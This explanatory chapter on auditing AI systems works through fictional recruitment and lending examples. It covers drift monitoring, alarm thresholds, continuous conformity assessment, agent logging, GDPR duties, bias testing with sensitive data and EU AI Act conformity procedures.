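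Auditors can learn a good deal from local tests without access to the model. Compact suggests trying new or hostile inputs and building a reference model to compare results. In its SmartLoan example, the system shows rejected applicants what would have changed the decision, such as a monthly income €500 higher. An auditor can resubmit the application with only the income raised by that amount. If the system rejects it again, the explanation was wrong.

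These tests cover only the inputs that the auditor tried. Compact therefore wants the report to disclose any restrictions on access.

### Who answers for which control?

When several companies contribute to one system, each may assume that another has checked a risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, addresses this with its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance controls. The June 2026 release includes a questionnaire with 320 questions and a new group of 13 controls on model security, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026).

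The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidelines for auditing each party. In the recruitment example, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) would apply to the company that trained the language model. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) would apply to the software company, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) to the office. Other guidelines cover cloud hosts and the platforms that connect models with applications.

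| Control | Model provider | Application provider | AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of training | Review code, data handling and infrastructure; interview staff | Check the model's supplier; if the company fine-tunes the model, audit that work directly | Check contracts and independent evidence from suppliers |
| Model documentation | Examine a sample of model cards for completeness and accuracy | Check digital signatures on models | Check that the customer obtains the documentation and uses it to assess risks |
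| Security testing | Check for attacks on the model, such as extraction or data poisoning | Check for prompt injection and data leaks through outputs | Check that someone has tested the bought-in components and the applications that use them |
| Deployment | Check documented approvals for releasing a model | Check approvals, results of trial releases and rollback tests | Check the security review, the business owner's sign-off and rollback plans |
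| Human supervision | Check processes that let people oversee the system | Almost the same text | Almost the same text |

A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, limitations and performance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data.

Under the customer guidelines, auditors should confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits. The customer should require certifications, audits or third-party assessments as evidence that training is secure, instead of accepting the provider's word, and should ask for a log of model changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Publication Peer Review*, a notice about the 2025 draft, describes the audit steps as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, so auditors still have to choose their own samples and pass marks.

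The division of work depends on each company describing its role correctly. If the software company trains the language model further on old applications but calls this "configuration", its auditor might check only the model's supplier, and nobody would examine the security of the additional training. The auditor should find out what the company did to the model before deciding which steps apply.

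A second gap is in documentation. For application providers, the steps under "Model Documentation" deal with digital signatures, which help show where a model came from and whether someone has altered it. The same steps appear under the control on model signing, so this is probably an editing mistake. Two neighbouring controls cover model cards, but an auditor who followed only the documentation control could confirm every signature without asking whether the software company had told the office that the model performs poorly in Italian.

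The customer guidelines have a similar problem, because several of their model security controls largely repeat the text for application providers. Under one control, the customer's auditor is supposed to examine the application provider's protections, which the recruitment office usually can't inspect. The repeated text also leaves unclear what the office itself should do, for example when the software company warns it that the model's performance has dropped.

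The text on human supervision is nearly identical for all three organisations, so each could produce a written process while nobody tests whether a manager can change an outcome. But the customer guidelines require a clear division of responsibilities with suppliers, which the office can use to assign this test. The model provider could document the errors reviewers should look for, and the software company could prove that an override reaches the final decision. The office would have to show that its managers have the time and authority to use the override.

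## What do auditors check in use, and how long does their opinion hold?

After release, an AI system can get worse through drift, its supplier can update the model, and staff can start using it for something new. Auditors of a running system check whether the organisation notices such changes and acts on them. These changes also limit how long an audit opinion stays useful.

When the alarm in the Swiss recruitment example goes off, the responsible team reviews the model and retrains it if necessary.

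### Accuracy and drift

Software can count rejections, but people have to judge which were right. The auditor checks that the office has staff assess a random sample of applications every month, that the sample includes rejected ones, and that the assessors don't see the system's recommendation first.

Checks for drift in the incoming data take less work, because nobody has to judge the cases. A common measure is the population stability index, which multiplies each category's change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. Suppose 95% of the training applications were in German and 5% in other languages, and the shares are now 75% and 25%. The index is (−0.20 × ln 0.789) + (0.20 × ln 5), or about 0.37. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that values below 0.1 indicate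 stable data and values above 0.25 indicate major drift.

A high index shows that the applications have changed, but the system may still handle them well. The index can also stay low while many of the system's answers become wrong. This may happen if the office starts to require a different qualification for the same job but the applications look the same.

In *Trustworthy AI Operations*, Fink, Helmer and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods for developing and running machine-learning systems do not adequately address trustworthiness and legal compliance. An auditor who sees a dashboard of accuracy and response times should therefore also ask for separate pass rates for women and men.

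### The alarm at 80%

The office planned for 90% accuracy, measured 85% in its test and set the alarm at 80%. If the three figures measure the same thing, it makes sense to set the alarm somewhat below the expected level because small samples vary by chance. Suppose the system stays at 85% and staff check 100 cases a month. An alarm set at 90% would go off in about 90% of months, and one set at 85% in about 43%. An alarm set at 80% would go off falsely in only about 7% of months, or less than once a year.

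So the alarm makes sense as a warning that the system has become worse than it was in the test, but it doesn't check whether the system meets the planned 90% accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the system makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 applications, twice as many as planned, without setting off the alarm. The auditor would ask who chose 80% and whether anyone separately compares the results with the 90% target. The Swiss Federal Audit Office also wants auditors to ask whether a lasting gap between expected and actual benefits leads the office using the system to reconsider its use.

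The alarm can also miss a decline it is meant to detect. Suppose true accuracy has fallen to 78%. In a sample of 100, the alarm goes off if 79 or fewer answers are correct. The expected number is 78, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.78 × 0.22), or about 4.1. The exact binomial probability of 80 or more correct answers, in which case the alarm does not go off, is about 37%. In a sample of 1,000, the expected number is 780 and the standard deviation is about 13.1. The alarm then misses the decline only if at least 800 answers are correct, which happens about 7% of the time.

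An office with 20,000 applications a year receives about 1,670 a month. With the larger sample, staff would have to reread 60% of them, and the system would save little work. With monthly samples of 100, the chance of missing the fall three months in a row is about 5%. But each month at 78% accuracy instead of 85% adds about 117 errors, so the office has to weigh the extra work of checking against the errors made before it detects the fall.

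### Logs, complaints and overrides

To test the logs, an auditor can pick a rejected applicant and ask the office to reconstruct the decision. The log should contain the time, the versions of the model and its settings, the system's recommendation, and the name of the person who made the final decision. If the log contains only the result, nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or from a manager.

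Auditors need to check complaints and incidents in both directions. They follow some complaints from arrival to correction, and they search the incident register for errors known from another source. If last month's sample contained 15 wrong recommendations and the register lists none of them, staff are not recording errors systematically. A short list of complaints is weak evidence of quality, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that the software made a mistake.

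The Swiss Federal Audit Office also asks whether decision-makers assess recommendations independently or accept them without question. Suppose the system passes 330 applicants to managers, who turn down only 20, and a later review finds that 140 of the 330 were unsuitable. The managers probably relied too much on the system. The auditor would look at how long they spent on each file and whether the share of recommendations they overrode had fallen over time.

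### Changes and actual use

To check changes, the auditor compares the change log with the approvals and then with the system itself. A digital fingerprint of the model file shows whether the version in use is the approved one. The auditor needs this second comparison because an unrecorded change won't appear in any sample from the log.

Prompts, the standing instructions to a language model, are easy to overlook. An employee might change one on a settings page, without the tests that a new software version would need. If the change tells the recruitment office's summary tool to stay under 50 words, the summaries may start leaving out part-time work. Similarly, if the personnel system that supplies the data starts using a new code for foreign diplomas, the model may treat those diplomas as missing.

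A retrained model needs the same tests as the first release, and its new labels need a close check. The office learns the outcome only for people it accepted, as with SmartLoan's repayment data, so a model retrained on successful hires may repeat its past mistakes. The auditor could ask whether staff independently assessed a random sample of rejected applications and added them to the training data.

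The auditor also compares actual use with approved use. The office approved the system for pre-selecting job applicants, but the auditor might find in the logs that one department uses it to rank employees for promotion. The earlier tests don't cover that task, even if the system performs it well.

### Retirement

After three years, the office in the Swiss example finds that a newer model gives much better results and retires the old one. Staff back up the application data, the model's parameters and the decision logs under the archiving rules, so others can still trace past decisions. They may have to delete other personal data. The Swiss Federal Audit Office also asks who is responsible after the shutdown and whether every component is fully deactivated.

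An auditor can test the shutdown by trying to send an application to the old system and by looking for user accounts and data transfers that still work. To test the archive, the auditor might choose a rejection from the second year and ask staff to trace it. Staff may be unable to do so because they saved the model but not the software needed to run it, or the logs but not the list that explains their codes.

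### How an opinion ages

An audit opinion covers a system on a given date or over a past period. Suppose an auditor concludes that the recruitment system met its criteria throughout 2026 and signs the report in February 2027. In March, the supplier replaces the language model that summarises applications. The opinion about 2026 is still correct, but the auditor tested summaries from a model that the office no longer uses.

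Findings about the office's controls, such as its approval process for new versions, may stay useful for longer, so a single expiry date for the whole opinion would be too late for some evidence and too early for the rest.

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes calendar-based reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessments triggered by events. Its schedules are only examples, and it is still a hypothesis that its method of allocating monitoring is beneficial. The table uses the supplier's change in March to compare the main remedies.

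| Remedy | What happens after the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Period reports | The report on 2027 covers the new model, but readers get it in February 2028 | Readers wait eleven months for evidence |
| Reviews triggered by changes | The auditor repeats the affected tests around the time of the change | Someone has to notice the change and recognise that it matters |
| Continuous auditing | Software measures the new model at once and then at set intervals | It covers only what software can measure |

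Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* puts the usual interval between audits at six to twelve months. More frequent audits would keep the evidence more current but cost more, and a sudden change could still make it outdated before the next audit. Auditors can also review a system when it changes, which directs their work to the systems that need it, provided that the supplier announces its updates. Slow drift has no obvious starting date, so it will trigger a review only if monitoring detects it.

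For this reason, some organisations combine the remedies. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes "continuous recertification", in which monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation. One of its examples is ACR Assess-AI, which monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities using automated checks, expert review and follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes flagging or downgrading certification for the most capable models after a material change.

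### The European specification for continuous audits

In January 2026, ETSI published a specification for continuous auditing-based conformity assessment (CABCA), which the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS helped write. The institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* calls it the first specification for tracking legal requirements for AI systems continuously and automatically.

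One of the specification's fictional examples is a company whose model forecasts sales for an online retailer. The process has these steps:

1. **Scoping (A0).** The company collects the requirements that apply to the system. If they conflict, law comes before harmonised standards, and harmonised standards come before industry practice and company policy. Here the company commits to monitoring drift that affects the forecasts.
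2. **Operationalisation (A1).** The company turns the requirements into quality dimensions, risks, measurable requirements, metrics and methods of measurement. It decides to compare current data with the training data every day and after each release, and sets a limit of 0.20 for the population stability index. Stakeholders approve the plan, which also configures the assessment software.
3. **Gathering evidence (A2).** The software takes the data and calculates an index of 0.27.
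4. **Analysis (A3).** It compares the result with the limit and records a failure.
5. **Reporting (A4).** After three days above the limit, the system's status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)".
6. **Follow-up (A5).** The company has until August 15, eight days after the report, to retrain the model and adjust how it prepares the data. Later measurements show whether this worked.

An assessment cycle can start on a schedule, after an update, or after a warning sign such as a security anomaly. The company may assess itself, give the results to an outside auditor, or use them to obtain a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate", which the certification body's software could renew or revoke based on current data. For systems with parts from several suppliers, the software can also query a supplier's assessment results, if the supplier provides them.

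CABCA would detect some problems much sooner than a yearly audit, but translating a requirement into a number can weaken it. In the second fictional example, an AI assistant summarises customers' support requests. Its answers and logs must contain no readable personal data, yet the metric allows detected personal data in up to 0.5% of them. The software detects it in 0.3% and reports that the system conforms, although that rate would mean 30 suspected leaks in 10,000 entries. The fictional engineers consider a limit of zero impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. That is a good reason to have someone check the 30 entries rather than assume that they are harmless. The tools can also miss real leaks.

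The company being audited sets the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measurements. Any risk it decides to accept drops out of the assessment. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts the scope where applicable, but could still depend on the company's data for everything after that. It would be sensible for the auditor to occasionally sample the raw logs directly.

The specification offers some protection against companies choosing convenient numbers, because they must justify their thresholds by the system's intended use and identify known sources of uncertainty in their measurements. The recruitment office would therefore have to justify its 80% alarm threshold and acknowledge the uncertainty of measuring from a sample of 100.

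There is little evidence so far of how well CABCA works. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, tried it on a system that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire for AI in medical devices. This proof of concept can show that the steps are feasible on one system, but not that continuous audits prevent more harm than yearly ones. An ETSI roadmap still lists comprehensive methods for continuous auditing as future work.

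Knoblauch and Großmann (2026) write in *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* that CABCA produces a "continuously valid declaration of conformity", but "continuously updated" would be more accurate. If a fault appears on Monday and the next measurement is on Friday, the declaration is wrong for four days, or longer if no metric covers the fault.

### Audits of agents in use

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and uses tools such as databases and email. Suppose the recruitment office uses an agent to check diplomas in a register, write to applicants and book interviews, and a suitable applicant receives a rejection that no manager approved. A log of only the final email would not show whether the agent misread the diploma, the register returned the wrong record, or someone had given the agent permission to reject people.

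*Auditable Agents* (2026) sets five conditions for an audit after an agent has acted, and argues that most current systems can't meet them with confidence. In the recruitment example, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Action recoverability:** the auditor can reconstruct each step, including the query to the register.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the records cover the agent's whole life, including its setup and later changes.
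- **Policy checkability:** the auditor can compare each action with a rule, such as the need for a manager's approval.
- **Responsibility attribution:** the auditor can trace the error to the component responsible for it.
- **Evidence integrity:** the auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the records.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of keeping such records. Developers should build logs of inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The organisation that uses the agent should protect the logs and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. The logged reasoning is useful, but a model generated it, so it is weaker evidence of why an agent acted than a logged tool call is of what the agent did.

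Auditors also need to sample whole tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. Auditors should also check what the agent can do, as well as what it has done. The Swiss Federal Audit Office asks whether an organisation has defined and documented how far an AI component may act within other systems. If the recruitment agent can delete files, an auditor could report that as a finding even if the agent has never deleted one.

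### Claims about continuous assurance of agents

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose to assess agents at the speed they work. Their method breaks a claim about a system into objectives, risks and tests. Each test passes or fails, and software combines the results into a weighted score for the claim.

They rate thirteen existing frameworks on a scale from 0 to 5 and find that none reaches level 4, "posture-ready", in governance, operations and audit together, while their own framework does. But they designed both the scale and their framework around the same model of assurance, so this result mainly shows that the framework has the features they were looking for. They demonstrate the framework on a fictitious firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, which illustrates the method but can't show whether it finds faults in practice.

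The scoring can also hide a failure. In the running example, the claim is that a model's performance remains acceptable and that the company detects and deals with drift. A daily drift check succeeds on 18 of 20 days, or 90%. This is below the 95% required for the risk it covers, so the risk fails. The overall claim needs only 90% for a green rating, so it passes, even though the failed check is the only evidence for it. The method records the exception and requires a remedy, but a manager who looks only at the colour would miss the failure.

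Weighting can make a serious failure barely visible in the overall score. In the Copilot example, a control meant to stop data from leaking to outside AI services has a weight of 0.10 within a branch that has a weight of 0.60. If that control failed completely, the overall score would fall by only 0.06. An auditor should therefore ask which controls must never fail and require each to pass separately.

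*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) makes more modest claims for its prototype, a customised version of ChatGPT that reads an agent's description, settings and sample tasks, and lists problems for the owner to fix. The prototype separates confirmed findings from reproducible risks and unknowns, so missing evidence doesn't count as a pass. It doesn't prove that an agent works correctly, and it runs continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler. Since the prototype is itself a language model, someone also has to check its findings.

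## Does a clean audit report show that data protection law is obeyed?

An auditor can give an AI system a clean report without examining whether the organisation behind it may lawfully use the personal data involved. For example, the BSI says that an audit under AIC4, the German government's catalogue for AI cloud services, does not show whether the provider lawfully processes or protects personal data, such as training data or users' inputs.

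Some AIC4 criteria still produce useful evidence. Criterion DM-02, for example, requires controls over who can access the data. If SmartLoan meets it, its applicants' data are better protected against theft, but SmartLoan may never have been entitled to train a model on those data.

IDW PS 861, the German accountants' standard, includes legal requirements among its criteria. According to Rödl & Partner's summary, these apply to a company's governance, its internal and external data sources, and its purchases of AI applications. The summary doesn't mention data protection, but a credit model uses personal data, so data protection law is among the requirements SmartLoan has to meet.

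How closely the auditor examines compliance with data protection law depends largely on SmartLoan's description of its system. If SmartLoan claims only that staff check the origin of all training data, the auditor can confirm the checks without deciding whether each use of the data was lawful. Readers should therefore check whether the report's criteria include specific data protection duties. Even an opinion that SmartLoan had met those duties would not bind a court or a data protection authority.

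### The duties and the evidence for them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The duties apply to each processing activity, and one AI system can involve several. SmartLoan trains its model on old loans, scores new applicants and checks the scores for bias. Even a flawless audit of the scoring would not show whether the training was lawful.

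| GDPR provision | Evidence an audit can supply | What remains a legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis (Article 6) | A list of the data uses with the basis for each; consent records | Whether the chosen basis really covers the use |
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | The data fields in use; the model's accuracy with and without each | Whether the benefit makes a field necessary |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | A dated assessment and its updates | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate |
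| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Decision logs, review times, overrides | Whether a person really decides; whether an exception applies |
| Audits of processors (Article 28) | The contract, inspection results, reports by other auditors | Whether the supplier is a processor and offers sufficient guarantees |
| Audits by the authority (Article 58) | Records the authority can demand and check | Whether the controller broke the law, and what it must do |
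| Certification (Articles 42 and 43) | A certificate, its scope and its criteria | Whether the controller actually complies |

**Lawful basis.** Article 6 lists six lawful bases for processing personal data, including consent, a contract with the person and the controller's legitimate interests. SmartLoan can probably rely on the contract basis to assess a loan application. It would also need a basis for training its next model on that application. It might claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the applicant's interests and rights. An auditor can check that someone did this weighing before the training began and got the facts right, but two competent lawyers could still disagree about the result.

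**Data minimisation.** Suppose SmartLoan's predictions are 88.1% accurate with the applicant's phone model as an input and 88.0% accurate without it. The auditor can report that the field produces one more correct prediction per thousand applications, but whether this makes the field necessary is a legal question.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess the impact on people's rights before it starts processing that is likely to put those rights at high risk. An auditor can compare the date of the assessment with the date the system went live, and the planned safeguards with those in operation. The AI system impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires could supply some of the content, but it meets Article 35 only if it covers everything the article requires, including the necessity and proportionality of the processing.

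Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SmartLoan's automatic rejections probably fall under it. If so, the company would need an exception, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract, and would normally have to let applicants contest the decision and have a person review it. Selling scores to other lenders can also fall under Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

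Article 28 requires a controller's contract with a processor to let the controller, or an auditor it appoints, audit the processor. SmartLoan could use this right to inspect the company that hosts its data. Article 58 gives data protection authorities much stronger powers. They can carry out audits, demand access to data and premises, order changes, ban processing and impose fines.

GDPR certification under Articles 42 and 43 covers processing operations and lasts at most three years. A data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, approves the criteria. Under Article 42, certification does not reduce the controller's responsibility for compliance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't count as GDPR certification, because it covers a management system and neither an authority nor the EDPB has approved its criteria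 under this process.

### What authorities tell auditors to check

*Requisitos para Auditorías de Tratamientos que incluyan IA* (2021), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, lists 25 control objectives for data protection audits of AI. They fall into five groups: identification and transparency, purpose, the technical and organisational foundations, data management, and verification. For purpose, the auditor checks that the organisation has documented what it wants to achieve with the AI and has recorded a legal basis for any secondary use.

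Auditors select the controls that fit the case. A system that can deny people essential services needs a more thorough audit than a spam filter. The AEPD wants the audit team to understand both the AI system and data protection law. It also states that the catalogue doesn't describe a full data protection audit, since it covers only what is directly linked to the AI component. SmartLoan could satisfy all 25 objectives and still break the law in another part of its lending business.

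Galdon Clavell (2024), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, presents many of the same controls as questions and links them to GDPR articles. The checklist adds a model card, a map of the whole system, and sections on sources of bias and bias tests. The EDPB commissioned it, but it doesn't represent the board's official position. Galdon Clavell warns that an organisation's own audit can differ from an inspection in which an authority may be looking for evidence of an infringement.

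She also acknowledges that an audit starts from an existing system and doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. The checklist partly makes up for this under Article 35 by having the auditor look for evidence that the organisation compared AI with other options, including some that use less sensitive data. If SmartLoan never considered a simple scorecard with five fields, the auditor could report that.

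The *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (2025), from Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), recommends technical and organisational measures for developing and running AI systems. Auditors could use these to cover some of what AIC4 leaves out. The Swiss Federal Audit Office, which works under Swiss law, wants auditors to check during operation whether combining data has made people identifiable again.

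### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, under the UK's version of the GDPR. The companies had agreed to take part. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), its auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The audits did not cover generative AI or biometric uses such as emotion detection in video interviews.

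The auditors made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes. The companies fully accepted 97% of the recommendations, partially accepted 3% and rejected none, but these figures don't show how many faults they corrected. The ICO followed up with some companies that still had significant risks or compliance problems, and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" its recommendations. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also be more cooperative than others.

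Most providers had reused candidates' data to train, test or maintain their tools, and many could not show that this was compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because a model can be just as accurate when its developer had no right to use the data.

One company said in its privacy information that it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. An auditor who read only the privacy information would have missed this, but checking the oldest profiles in the database would probably have revealed it.

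Limits on keeping data can also make an auditor's work harder. The ICO tells developers to delete training and test data they no longer need, but a later auditor may want those data to repeat a test. Galdon Clavell's checklist therefore covers whether the organisation has a policy for keeping a sample of training data for audits, and whether that policy addresses the risks to the people in the sample.

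Several providers had wrongly classified themselves as processors, and some had tried to pass all responsibility to the recruiters who used their tools. In the ICO's view, a provider that trains a central model on data from several recruiters is the controller for that training. If an auditor accepted the label in the contract, the audit could omit most of the provider's duties. One provider's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the provider's.

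AI agents can complicate these roles further. Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* reports that the Spanish authority wants controllers to document an agent's data flows and identify the role of each third party. If SmartLoan's agent sends payslips to an outside translation service, for example, an auditor should find that service in the documentation.

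A good result in an external bias test does not show that an AI tool complies with data protection law. One company hired an external organisation to test its candidate search tool for bias, using only artificial data. The company also inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and other profile information, and let recruiters filter candidates by these characteristics. The ICO considered this unlikely to be fair or to have an appropriate lawful basis.

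The ICO (2024) also published questions for employers to ask before they buy a recruitment tool. This is sensible because an employer that uses such a tool usually has its own data protection duties, regardless of the findings in the provider's audit report.

### Sensitive data in bias tests

A test for ethnic bias usually requires data on applicants' ethnic origin. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing this and other special categories of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and age are not special categories, so SmartLoan can compare its approval rates for women and men under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

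The ICO found that several of the providers it audited guessed candidates' ethnicity, often from their names. It treats inferred ethnicity as special category data, so the restriction on such data still applies. Providers often made these guesses without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. They could estimate ethnicity only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and generally couldn't show that the results were reliable enough for bias tests.

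Wrong guesses can hide discrimination. Many of the providers used the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose SmartLoan approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 450 of 1,000 from another. The second group's rate is 75% of the first's, so the model fails. Now suppose the software assigns one in five people in each group to the wrong group, regardless of whether SmartLoan approved them:

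| | True groups | Guessed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 600 of 1,000 | 480 + 90 = 570 of 1,000 |
| Approved in group B | 450 of 1,000 | 360 + 120 = 480 of 1,000 |
| B's rate as a share of A's | 75% | 84% |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

The model is the same in both columns. An auditor who receives only the second column could report a pass, so auditors should ask how the company determined each person's group.

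The ICO prefers data that candidates supply themselves, for example in an optional survey after the recruitment process. One provider added the answers to anonymous profiles and used them to make its training and test data representative. It put candidates who hadn't answered into a separate set for further checks. But people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer such surveys, and small groups may supply too few answers for a useful comparison.

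### The wider legal basis since 2026

The EU AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and were to enter into force three days later.

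The permission was extended because bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system, or in systems that don't count as high-risk. The amending regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. Providers of high-risk systems can also rely on the permission now to prepare for duties that mostly start later.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

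- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation uses state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
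- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its processing records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

An auditor can check much of this. For the condition on other data, SmartLoan could present a trial in which data on synthetic applicants did not reveal a known difference in approval rates. For access, the auditor could compare the list of authorised staff with the database log. Whether the processing was strictly necessary is still a legal judgement. SmartLoan would also have to comply with the GDPR alongside the new article, for example by having a lawful basis under Article 6 of the regulation.

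Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment creates no obligation to test for bias. The regulation's sentence on this point covers the newly added groups. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty under Article 10 to examine their data for bias. A company that deploys a low-risk system may therefore use sensitive data to test for bias, but it doesn't have to run a test unless another law requires it.

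The ban on access by other parties could hinder outside auditors. Article 4a doesn't mention auditors, so it is unclear whether one hired by SmartLoan could look at applicants' ethnic origin. To be cautious, the auditor could write or inspect the test code, watch SmartLoan's authorised staff run it, and receive only totals for each group. The auditor would still need to check that the staff had used the right data, perhaps by having them compare the file's record count and digital fingerprint with figures recorded earlier.

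The deletion rule also affects when an audit can take place. If SmartLoan corrects a bias in March and deletes the sensitive data, an auditor who arrives in November can't repeat the test. SmartLoan should either invite the auditor before the deletion or keep the code, the group totals and the access log, none of which needs to contain any individual's ethnic origin.

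## Does a clean audit report satisfy product law?

A clean audit report doesn't satisfy product law on its own. The EU AI Act is a product law that requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a fixed procedure before the system goes on the market or into use. An auditor's report can supply some of the evidence for that procedure but can't replace it, whichever standard the auditor followed.

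### From legal requirement to CE marking

EU laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products state in general terms what a product must achieve and leave most of the technical detail to standards. The manufacturer shows that the product meets the requirements, declares this in writing and puts the CE marking on it. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the template for these laws, calls the first step "conformity assessment".

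Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including assessments of people's creditworthiness. SmartLoan, the fictional lender, would therefore go through these steps as the provider of its scoring model:

1. It works out what the Act requires. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system.
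2. It chooses the standards it will follow, or another way to meet the requirements.
3. It carries out the conformity assessment.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
5. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital, and registers the system in an EU database.

National market surveillance authorities can check all this afterwards, order corrections and take a system off the market. SmartLoan adds the CE marking itself, possibly before any authority has looked at the model, so the marking isn't an official approval.

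The choice in step 2 matters because harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. If SmartLoan follows one, an authority needs evidence that it does not conform before objecting on a point the standard covers. SmartLoan may use another method, but then has to justify it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that a standard gets this status after the Commission has requested it, a European standards organisation has written it, and the Commission has reviewed it, found it satisfactory and published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

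A European standard without that reference creates no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 21, 2026) counts only one harmonised standard for the Act, which is not ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who carries out the assessment?

| System | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III | Credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking | The provider |
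| Biometric uses in Annex III | Software that identifies people in a crowd | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I | Machinery, cars, aircraft | Whoever the law on that product requires; most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly |

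SmartLoan's model belongs in the first row. Under Annex VI of the Act, the company carries out the assessment without a notified body. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

No independent practitioner gives a conclusion in the legal procedure, so it isn't assurance in the accountants' sense. A clean report under IDW PS 861 could therefore give SmartLoan's customers an outsider's opinion, which the legal procedure doesn't provide. But SmartLoan would still have to carry out its own assessment and sign the declaration.

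An auditor should also check how a provider has classified its system. Some systems on the Annex III list are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its judgement. SmartLoan can't use the exemption because its model profiles people.

Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications to the Act's technical requirements. The Commission can adopt common specifications where standards are missing. In October 2026 there were no harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15. If neither standards nor common specifications are available in time, every provider of a biometric system on the list will need an outside assessment. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities,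 the market surveillance authority does that assessment instead of a notified body.

A notified body has stronger rights than most voluntary auditors. Under Annex VII, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them, and it can demand more evidence or run its own tests. If all other reasonable means fail, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It keeps auditing the quality management system after issuing a certificate.

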